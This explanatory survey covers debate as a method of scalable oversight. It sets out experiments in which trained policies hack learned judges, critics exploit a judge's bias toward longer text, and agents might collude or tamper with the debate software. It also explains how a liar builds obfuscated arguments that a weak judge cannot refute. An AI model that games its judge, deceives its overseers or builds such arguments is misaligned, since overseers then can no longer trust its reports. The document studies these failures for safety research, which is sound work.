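A better judge should be harder to hack, but it isn't clear whether the judge's own ability matters most or its ability relative to the policy. This matters to a developer who uses each generation of models to judge the next. If the speed of judge hacking depends on the gap between judge and policy, better models won't slow it as long as the gap stays the same. If it depends on the judge's own ability, each new judge should take longer to hack than the last. Kenton and colleagues found that a policy hacked a weakened judge faster, but weakening the judge both lowers its ability and changes the gap, so the result doesn't show which matters more.

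Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations. The study paired policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion, in twelve combinations, on grade-school mathematics. It counted a judge as fooled once its rate of accepting wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting value to 100%. In one planned comparison, the smaller policy faced a 3-billion-parameter judge and the larger one faced a 7-billion-parameter judge. The first judge had the bigger advantage over its policy. If that gap determined how soon a judge was fooled, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second, but its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

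Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training shifted less toward accepting wrong answers by the end of it (a rank correlation of −0.69 across the twelve combinations). Judge size was a less reliable predictor. Against the smaller policy, judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families ended up 37%, 67% and 85% of the way to accepting every wrong answer.

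These results favour the judge's own ability over the gap as the explanation, but twelve combinations were too few to separate the two statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% against 61%), so the study provides little evidence about judges weaker than the agents they assess. The study also needs independent replication, since Wang is the sole author and Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and drafted the manuscript under Wang's direction.

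Training on a judge's verdicts did not make any of Wang's policies measurably better at mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers before training on its verdicts and 91% after, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Training on the correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so the judge may not have been the only obstacle for the smaller policy.

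Letting the judge reason before it rules seems to help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies severely hacked judges that ruled without reasoning, while policies trained with reasoning judges improved according to gpt-oss-120b. This much larger judge had supplied the preference labels used to train the smaller judges but did not reward the policies directly. Wang points out, however, that the policies trained with reasoning judges earned some of their high scores with adversarial outputs. The larger judge was therefore not a dependable substitute for the truth, which is a problem for Kenton and colleagues' suggestion of using a stronger judge to measure progress on tasks without known answers.

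### Training with an opponent

In an early test of whether better debaters make a judge more accurate, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to argue for assigned answers about stories. The judge could read only quoted passages from the stories. Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a consultant produced no similar gain. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had before training.

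Rebuttal contributed little to these results. The judge was right 77% of the time in debate and 75% when it read arguments for both answers from consultants who had not seen the other side's arguments. In every debate, one debater had to argue for the wrong answer, so the experiment could not test whether training would make a model's own answers more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 using competition mathematics. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of debate training. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The policy solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

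A single policy played both debaters. As Alice, it wrote a solution, and as Bob, it read that solution and wrote a critique. The judge read both and ruled on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward r was the share of eight sampled verdicts that favoured her, and Bob's was 1 − r. If six favoured her, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Both roles had a private space for reasoning that the judge could not see.

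The developer would deploy only Alice's first answer, so Bob's critiques don't have to be fair as long as they lead Alice to write better solutions. In the earlier example, the unnoticed mistake spread because the judge accepted it 99% of the time and accepted correct answers only 90% of the time. If Bob exposes the mistake often enough to lower its acceptance rate to 50%, training makes correct answers more common, even if his unfair objections lower their acceptance rate to 60%. Training can therefore improve Alice even if the judge rejects many of her correct solutions, as long as it rejects wrong ones more often.

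Without an opponent, accuracy on problems held out of training peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With debate, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. A policy trained on verified answers, which served as an approximate upper limit, reached 77.3%. Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and training on verified answers.

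This percentage is less certain than the underlying two-point gain. It comes from three runs without an opponent, four with debate and one with verified answers. If the verified-answer run had peaked at 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same gain would have been about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

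The experimenters consider debate's stable accuracy more useful than its slightly higher peak. Without known answers, a developer cannot see when accuracy has peaked and may train well past that point. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions and partly because the experimenters cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable.

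### The judge's correlation with the truth

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts match the truth. It is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where FP and FN count the false positives and false negatives, TP the right answers the judge accepts and TN the wrong answers it rejects.

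The judge in the earlier macro-F1 example, which accepts 665 of 700 right answers and 120 of 300 wrong ones, has an MCC of 0.61. If the policy learns to write more convincing wrong answers and the judge accepts 240 of the 300, the judge's MCC falls to 0.23. The policy's average reward rises from 0.785 to 0.905, although it solves no more problems.

Without an opponent, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it checked less thoroughly. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

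Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so it had to rely more on what the debaters said. Adding Bob's critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further. With the reply, the policy's accuracy came close to the level reached through debate with the standard judge. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, a reply brought no benefit, probably because the critique alone had already kept the judge's MCC stable.

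The result gives some support to the original argument for debate, that further replies help a judge who cannot settle the matter alone. But the arguments were disappointing. Bob relied heavily on false claims about Alice's solution, and Alice's reply became more aggressive. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without the reply.

The policy also stopped following instructions to deceive. In one test, the experimenters told Alice to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower but peaked close to the usual level during training, both with and without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than hiding an error. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction is easier to train away than a disposition a model has already learned. They also warn that agents already inclined to collude could fool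 the judge together.

### Trained and frozen critics

Bob, the critic, learned alongside Alice in these experiments. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, Kenton and colleagues got results similar to or worse than those of ordinary RLAIF. They concluded that the critic must train too, but published no figures for these runs. The failure fits their suspicion about fixed sources of reward, because a frozen judge advised by a frozen critic is still a fixed system, and the policy can learn which mistakes get past both.

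Experiments by Gould and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment cast some doubt on whether the critic needs to improve. They selected among existing answers rather than training a model. In their main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. The group then used *best-of-n* selection, which draws n solutions from the pool and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance of selecting the top-scoring solution of the 50 is 2% when n is 1 and 33% when n is 20, the largest value they used. They could strengthen the critic in the same way, by keeping the critique that lowered a solution's score the most.

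On ten programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect and improved accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear further difference on these questions or across the full set of 28, which also included visual puzzles and formal proofs. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

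The difference in method may explain why the two groups disagree about the critic. Best-of-20 selection only picks from answers the original model already writes, and it treats each question separately. Training can make a rare behaviour common and carry it from one problem to the next, so a fixed critic might hold up under selection but fail during training. Arcadia Alignment suggests that stronger critics may matter only once the policy has begun to exploit ordinary ones.

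The tasks also differed. Gould and colleagues chose questions that Sonnet solved between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. On programming and puzzles, however, adding the critic and rebuttal brought accuracy close to its ceiling, so a stronger critic could add little. With so few questions, they could not rule out a small effect in either direction. With rebuttals, the debaters' responses cost about $500 per question.

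### When the critic exploits the judge

In their first debate runs, Kenton and colleagues let Bob write critiques of any length. The critiques grew much longer, and Bob won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards longer text. Accuracy then collapsed. Bob also benefited from speaking second, because he could tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while she had to write a solution that would withstand any critique. When Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, she gets nearly the same reward for correct and wrong solutions, so she can learn little from it.

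The experimenters solved this by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. Bob could still reason privately at any length. All the successful results came from debates with such a limit. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

The learned judge therefore provided a useful reward only when a protocol rule limited what the critic could do. Measuring the judge's accuracy on Alice's solutions alone would not have revealed the need for that rule, because the problem arose from Bob's critiques. Unlike the ledger dispute's rule that subtotals must add up, the word limit is not supported by a theorem. Kenton and colleagues found by experiment that it worked with this judge on these problems. A different judge might need a stricter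 limit or have a weakness that a short critique can exploit.

Bob behaved the same way whether his prompt told him to be honest and confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against Alice, because his reward rose only when the judge rejected her answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. Even with the word limit, he sometimes raised trivial objections. At 150 words he occasionally dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

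Other changes to the procedure made judge hacking worse. Kenton and colleagues trained without an opponent but with solutions split into short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary RLAIF and eventually fell faster. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions also sped up hacking, because the judge favoured solutions for reasons other than correctness.

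In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but judge hacking grew worse during training as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Both can happen because training can still favour correct solutions when the judge rejects too many of them. Arcadia Alignment likewise argues that, in training generally, the judge's signal must be informative on average but need not become more accurate.

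Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues partly to the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was already good at solving and judging before training, so it had little room to improve. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the problems harder for it. Some of the later gain may therefore come from the model learning to work within that limit. In the Gemini experiment, the policy still had to learn both to solve the problems and to find errors in solutions. But the two studies also used different models and training methods, and no experiment has shown which difference mattered.

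The 150-word limit can also prevent Bob from explaining a real error, because some errors take longer to explain, especially to a judge who could not have found them alone. The judge may then accept the flawed solution, in which case training will reward it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may prevent substantive criticism as well as judge hacking.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob using the known answers. Bob learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. Either problem could limit what debate achieves even when the critic can recognise the error.

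Kenton and colleagues could test their word limits against known answers. On a task without known answers, a developer would still notice if the critic started winning nearly every debate, but could not tell whether the judge was too easily persuaded or the solutions were bad.

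## What the rules of a debate can guarantee

The rules of the ledger dispute have a proven guarantee, unlike the word limit on Bob's critiques. But ledgers are an easy case because anyone can split a sum in half. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts questions by the time or memory needed to answer them, shows which other questions a weak judge can settle this way.

### P, NP and PSPACE

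Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to answer a question grows with the question's length n, regardless of the computer's speed. A question belongs to the class P if some procedure answers it in *polynomial time*, meaning in fewer steps than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists consider this growth manageable. If a procedure takes n³ steps, doubling the length of the question multiplies the work by eight, whereas if it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding a single symbol doubles the work.

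A question belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time, however hard the proof is to find. Suppose a university wants to fit its exams into ten slots so that no student has two at once. Finding such a timetable may require searching a huge number of arrangements, but checking a proposed timetable takes a single pass through the student lists.

PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the rules cap the number of moves. A computer can try every line of play in turn and reuse the same memory for each, so it needs little memory but an enormous amount of time. A "yes" has no obvious short proof, because a winning strategy must include a reply to everything the opponent might do.

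P lies inside NP, which lies inside PSPACE. Most theorists believe that each class is larger than the one before, but nobody has even proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

Irving and colleagues used these classes to compare forms of supervision. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer the questions in P. If one agent supplies an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can answer the questions in NP. If two agents argue against each other for enough turns, the judge can answer the questions in PSPACE.

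### A formula as a debate

Suppose x, y and z can each be true or false, and Alice makes this claim:

There is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z) true.

Logicians write "there is" as ∃ and "for every" as ∀, and call a pattern such as ∃x ∀y ∃z *alternating quantifiers*. Alice and Bob can settle the claim by playing a game. Alice wants the formula to be true, so she chooses x. Bob wants it to be false, so he then chooses y. Finally, Alice chooses z, and the judge substitutes the three values and checks the three brackets.

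The claim is true, so Alice can win. She makes x true, which satisfies the first bracket. The other two brackets hold whenever y and z differ, so she waits for Bob to choose y and sets z to the opposite. Now suppose Alice makes the stronger claim that one choice of x and z works for every y (∃x ∃z ∀y). She has to commit to z before Bob chooses y. Bob then sets y equal to z, and one of the last two brackets fails. The stronger claim is false, and Bob can defeat it whatever Alice chooses.

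The judge checks only one of the eight combinations of values, although the claim concerns all of them. With 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, and the judge would still check only one.

The 2018 theorem extends this to all of PSPACE. For any question in the class, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a formula with alternating quantifiers.

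The halving method from the ledger dispute shows why. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states, so if it has not finished after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never finish. Alice claims that the computer ends with "yes" within that time, and she writes down its state at the halfway point. If her claim is false, her account of at least one half of the run must be wrong, whatever state she writes. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice writes down its midpoint, and they repeat this until the judge has only a single step to check. For a computer with 1,000 bits of memory, the run could last 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but the debate ends after 1,000 rounds.

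A debate of this kind cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by playing through the possible exchanges one at a time, as it could with Go.

Halving works only if each state determines the next. If chance is involved, a dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes herself. She could claim that 100 coin tosses all came up heads, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, and a judge who checks one toss would accept this because heads is a plausible result of any single toss. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, restores the theorem. But Irving and colleagues doubted that real agents could learn to play that version, and they left finding a more natural protocol as an open problem.

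They also called the comparison with complexity classes an analogy. The theorem assumes agents with unlimited computing power and a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake. The theorist can also choose a judge to suit the question, which nobody can do with human judges. They did not expect practical systems to answer every question in PSPACE, but they took the result as a sign that the judge's weakness need not limit what the agents can safely be trained to do.

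### Forerunners in complexity theory

The theorem adapts an older result to AI. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) describes a computer that can branch in two ways. At an existential branch, it accepts if at least one continuation leads to acceptance, and at a universal branch, only if all of them do. *Favorite Theorems* (2006), a blog post on the result, presents the computation as a game in which one player chooses at the existential branches and an opponent chooses at the universal ones. The computer accepts if the first player has a winning strategy.

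Chandra and colleagues proved that time on such a machine matches memory on an ordinary one, up to squaring. The same squaring appears in the halving game, where Alice writes an m-bit state in each of m rounds, so the debate is roughly m² bits long.

In the 1990s, Feige and Kilian studied *refereed games*, in which a judge exchanges messages with two competing agents. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* recounts that, with polynomially many turns, these games can settle every question in EXP, the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time. The judge can hide information from the agents, according to *Class Description*, a catalogue entry on these games. If the judge's random choices are public, the games can settle only the questions in PSPACE, a class that EXP contains and that is probably smaller. A judge may therefore be able to settle harder questions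 by questioning the agents privately.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed the idea for practical use in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer sends a calculation to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length. Their prototype, Quin, handled ordinary Windows programs on live cloud servers. Canetti and colleagues report that one protocol from this line of work is now used commercially to give competing agents a reason to be truthful.

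This kind of protocol is practical partly because it assumes that liars have limited computing power, whereas the 2018 theorem holds even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The protocol relies on hash functions, which reduce a large file to a short fingerprint, and it is secure only if a cheating server cannot find two files with the same fingerprint.

### Cross-examination

A polynomial-time judge may still have too much to do. If it takes n³ steps on a question n symbols long, a question of 1,000 symbols would take a billion steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little the judge could read and still always reach the right verdict when the honest side plays correctly. They call the smallest sufficient number of bits, counting those read from both the question and the debate, the question's *debate query complexity*.

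Their main tool is *cross-examination*. One agent writes out an entire computation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same name for a different form of debate, whose theoretical counterpart is NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP.

For example, suppose a payment is valid only if at least two of a company's three directors signed it. The first and third directors signed, so the payment is valid, but Alice claims it is not. A *circuit*, a network of simple logical operations called gates, can work out the answer in four steps. The table shows the correct value of each gate (1 for true, 0 for false) and three ways Alice might lie.

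| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Lie A | Lie B | Lie C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directors 1 and 2 both signed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Director 1 or director 2 signed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Director 3 signed and gate 2 is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Gate 1 or gate 3 is 1 (final answer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice has to write 0 for gate 4, or she concedes the dispute. In lie A, she gives correct values everywhere else, so Bob points to gate 4. The judge reads Alice's own values for gates 1 and 3, which are 0 and 1, and sees that gate 4 should be 1. In lie B, she changes gate 3 to hide this, so Bob points to gate 3. In lie C, she changes gate 2 as well, so her figures no longer match the first director's signature, which the judge can read directly.

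The same argument covers circuits of any size. If every value followed from the inputs to its gate, every value would be correct, including the final answer. So if the final answer is false, at least one value doesn't follow from its gate's inputs, and Bob can point to that gate. If Alice has made no mistakes, any gate Bob points to will pass the check.

The number of bits the judge reads follows directly. With all logarithms taken to base 2, it takes log(size) bits to say which gate Bob means, where size is the number of gates. The judge reads these, then one bit for the value Alice gave that gate and two for its inputs, so the total is at most

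log(size) + 3.

For a circuit of a million gates, the gate number takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The judge reads 23 bits in all, 20 of them only to locate the gate, and evaluates just that one gate.

Without Bob, the judge would have to search for the fault. If Alice has hidden one faulty gate among a million, a judge who checks 1,000 gates at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Alice has to write out a million values for this, even though the judge reads almost none of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version with a much shorter debate, in which the agents trace a path through the circuit from the final answer to a single input. The judge reads the whole path and that input, which together are one bit more than the circuit's depth. If a million gates form a balanced tree 20 gates deep, the judge reads 21 bits, two fewer than in cross-examination. If they form a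 circuit 1,000 gates deep, the judge reads 1,001 bits, but still only 23 in cross-examination.

### How much the judge has to read

Cross-examination can also reduce the judge's own work. Suppose the judge would normally run a long procedure on the debate transcript to decide who won. Alice can instead write out that procedure step by step, and Bob can point to a step she got wrong. The judge then checks only that step. If the procedure needs a circuit of n³ gates, the judge reads 3 log n + 3 bits.

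Every PSPACE question has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues can reduce the number of bits the judge reads to O(log n), meaning at most a constant multiple of log n for long questions. Their main theorem is that the questions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is slightly larger than PSPACE because it allows the judge one polynomial-sized table of hints for all questions of the same length.

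No questions outside the class qualify. Suppose the judge reads k bits, choosing each position after seeing the previous bits. Each bit has two possible values, so across all possible disputes the judge can read at most 2ᵏ − 1 different positions. When k is a constant multiple of log n, this number is polynomial. A polynomial-sized table can therefore describe everything the judge might do, and the agents can leave out any round the judge never reads. This leaves an ordinary debate of polynomial length, which a computer with polynomial memory can evaluate.

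The same count sets a minimum for k. If the answer can depend on any of n input bits, the judge must be able to read any one of them, so k must be greater than log n. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is 20. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers the minimum only slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a randomised judge with an error rate of at most one third still needs at least log n − 3 bits.

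The paper concludes that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits of a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. That figure is close to the minimum, so it is too optimistic as a general estimate. The paper's formula gives 43 bits if the circuit has n² gates and 63 if it has n³, which are still very small numbers. The judge may never need to read that many. Proving that some question in NP requires log n + 6 bits would also prove that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound the paper cites for any specific problem is about 5n.

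In an earlier paper, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter with time to hear only a few moments of a debate between two candidates. They proved that for any PSPACE question, the voter can read a constant number of bits of the debate, at randomly chosen positions, and name the right winner with high probability. This doesn't contradict the log n minimum, because the constant leaves out the bits of the question itself, which the voter can read in full.

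In Condon and colleagues' scheme, the candidates must write their statements in an error-correcting code. The code turns even a small change in a statement into differences at many positions, so a random check is likely to find one. A person could hardly follow a debate written this way. In cross-examination, Bob finds the fault, so Alice can write her computation in plain form.

### Why the agents can be opaque

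These theorems describe an agent only by its *strategy*, the rule that determines its next statement from the question and the debate so far. As in the ledger dispute, the guarantee covers every strategy of the dishonest side, so it holds whether that agent lies deliberately, believes its own mistakes or produces statements at random.

Giving each debater access to the other's *activations*, the internal signals of its neural network, would not strengthen the theoretical guarantee, because an opponent with unlimited computing power can find the best reply without them. Irving and colleagues thought such access might still help in training. They expected it to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

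An opaque judge is more of a problem, because Alice can write out the judge's procedure only if she knows it, and nobody has a circuit diagram of a human judge or a usable one of a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open question. The human-judgement oracle that other theorists use is opaque too. Li and colleagues let both the debaters and the judge query it, and aim for protocols that query it as rarely as possible. If Alice and Bob disagree about the oracle's answer, the judge can query it, but the debaters cannot break the answer down into smaller steps.

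### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume a capable opponent, a correct judge, optimal play and a computation the agents can carry out. Anyone who relies on the theorems for real AI systems has to justify each assumption.

Cross-examination fails if Bob overlooks the faulty gate. Irving and colleagues warn that an Alice much stronger than Bob may be able to tell lies he cannot refute. They suggest using the same model for both roles, which makes the debaters equally capable but may give them the same blind spots. Bob must also want to win, but a sufficiently capable agent might tamper with the software that runs the debate so that both sides win every time. Opacity therefore still matters, because nobody can look inside Bob to confirm that he is an honest opponent.

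The judge in the proofs checks a logic gate or a single step of a computation, but a human judge may face a step in an argument on an unfamiliar subject. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents dispute a proof thousands of pages long, and the debate narrows to one inference. The agents agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. The agent attacking the proof cannot move on to another step, because it has committed to saying where the first mistake is.

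The example works because the inference depends only on its form. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, since an agent might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Other conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence that have to be weighed together. A debate can handle this if the weighing is a simple operation such as addition, because the dispute can then narrow to one item, as it does in the ledger. It is less clear what the judge should check when the evidence doesn't combine so simply. Even a few wrong judgments on such questions can cause more trouble than the judge's error rate suggests, for the same reason as in entry 613.

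Optimal play is hard even for an honest agent. Suppose Alice's claim is true, but she has a one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake at each gate. If she writes out a million gates, she has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. Bob can then point to a mistake and win, even if it made no difference to her final answer. Irving and colleagues accepted that no practical system would play optimally. They hoped that agents close to the optimum would still try to be honest and would only miss some arguments, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

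Finally, the agents need enough time to find the answer and defend it. An agent that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to play the formula game perfectly with 100 variables by trying every combination. Cleverer methods solve many such formulas quickly, but no known method is fast on all of them. For questions like this, Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward an agent for admitting ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified. Suppose a debate about a board game can last only 100 moves, and Alice says the game takes too long to settle in that time. The agents play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice was wrong to plead ignorance. A developer would notice if agents admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice if they failed to admit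 it when they should have.

The theorems also assume that Bob has unlimited time to find the faulty step in Alice's argument. If finding it would take more time than any real agent has, a false claim can win even when both agents are capable and the judge makes no mistakes.

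## False arguments that take too long to refute

In the ledger dispute, the honest agent can always find the false subtotal by adding up the entries. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people and began to doubt that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a harder dispute.

### Physics debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates between two people who knew physics well, one of whom had to defend a wrong answer, before a judge who knew much less. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

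Free-form debates fell short of this, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them, because the liars dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The team then made the debaters split each argument into a few short claims, choose one disputed claim and spend the next round on it alone. The liars exploited vague wording instead. They could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it, whichever suited the claim under attack. The team responded by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent that had not seen the later rounds, though human debaters could only imitate such a copy.

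The rules also let a debater give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim to argue about. As Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021), an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times and still gain overall, because reaching the mistake wins the debate. A dishonest debater who does this to search a sound argument finds no mistake and loses the points.

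This rule works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that a liar can often make a long argument for a conclusion both debaters know is false, without either of them being able to tell which step is wrong. This is called an *obfuscated argument*, and they found no rule change that dealt with it.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a milder tactic, in which the liar keeps making misleading points that take a long time to answer until the judge runs out of patience. A more patient judge would defeat this tactic, but not an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater has no answer to it.

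### One false step in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build these arguments. The liar picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The liar then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these statements by the same method.

The recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend F, which is false. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. Her argument has two steps:

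1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one step is wrong: step 1 if A is false, or step 2 if A is true. Bob cannot say which without working out whether A is true. Alice can split step 1 again by picking another such statement, B, and making two claims: that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. She splits step 2 in the same way with a third statement. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, one of 1,024 claims is false, and the chance for each is about 0.1%.

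Barnes and Christiano also give an example using RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that is the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a feasible time. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,024 ranges, chosen so that the factor seems equally likely to be in any of them, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Of her 1,024 claims, 1,023 are true. Bob knows from the quick test that one is false, but he would have to narrow down the secret factor to say which, so he can only pick a range at random.

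Bob's honest objection is that one of the steps is wrong and he doesn't know which. A liar can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose the judge thinks at first that Alice's argument is as likely to be sound as obfuscated. If the judge checks one of the 1,024 steps at random and finds it correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.02%, because an obfuscated argument would pass that check 1,023 times out of 1,024. After 100 correct steps the probability is 52.6%, and it takes 971 to reach 95%. Barnes and Christiano point out that a judge who can check that many steps could have both debaters write out their whole arguments and check every step, without holding a debate.

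The calculation also assumes that the judge never misjudges a step. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, each with around 30 claims, the two sides' largest disagreement about any single claim was roughly 100% confidence against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano considered that too much to ask of a person.

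No default rule solves the problem. Liars can win by obfuscating if an argument stands until somebody finds a flaw in it, but if a vague objection is enough to defeat an argument, every long honest argument loses. The rules could call such debates a draw, but *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) observes that a liar can then force one. Barnes told Filan that forced draws worried her as much as wins by liars, because a protocol that keeps producing draws is unusable.

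### How good the evidence is

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would be a problem in a real debate. An honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof behind the quick test are much easier to find than prime factors are. Failing to find a mistake is therefore good evidence that the proof is sound, whereas failing to find a factor is no evidence that there isn't one. They were more worried by the physics questions, where they saw no comparable way to tell the arguments apart. They could build obfuscated arguments for all the questions they were studying. These arguments were long, and a single error could invalidate them, but the same was true of many honest arguments. The liar's argument didn't reflect how anyone had reached the answer, but an honest expert who answers by intuition must also construct an argument for the judge.

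An expert may find an argument suspicious but be unable to justify this to the judge. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might find an argument suspicious because arguments from energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

She also said that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. It had constructed a number of these arguments and judged informally that the flaws were hard to find. A reader of *Debate update* asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, saying that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in these experiments and is likely to be where debates end up in some settings. The physics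 debates show that clever people came up with the tactic while trying to win, but they can't show how often a trained model would find it, or whether a model that had practised spotting such arguments would still miss the flaw.

### Debaters with limited time

The 2018 theorem remains true, but it doesn't apply to debaters that could exist. In the halving game for a computer with 1,000 bits of memory, Bob may have to rerun 2⁹⁹⁹ steps to learn which half of Alice's account is false. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that capable models would represent such problems compactly and could unpack whichever part the judge needed to see, but they came to think this was too optimistic. In their view, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own computing resources.

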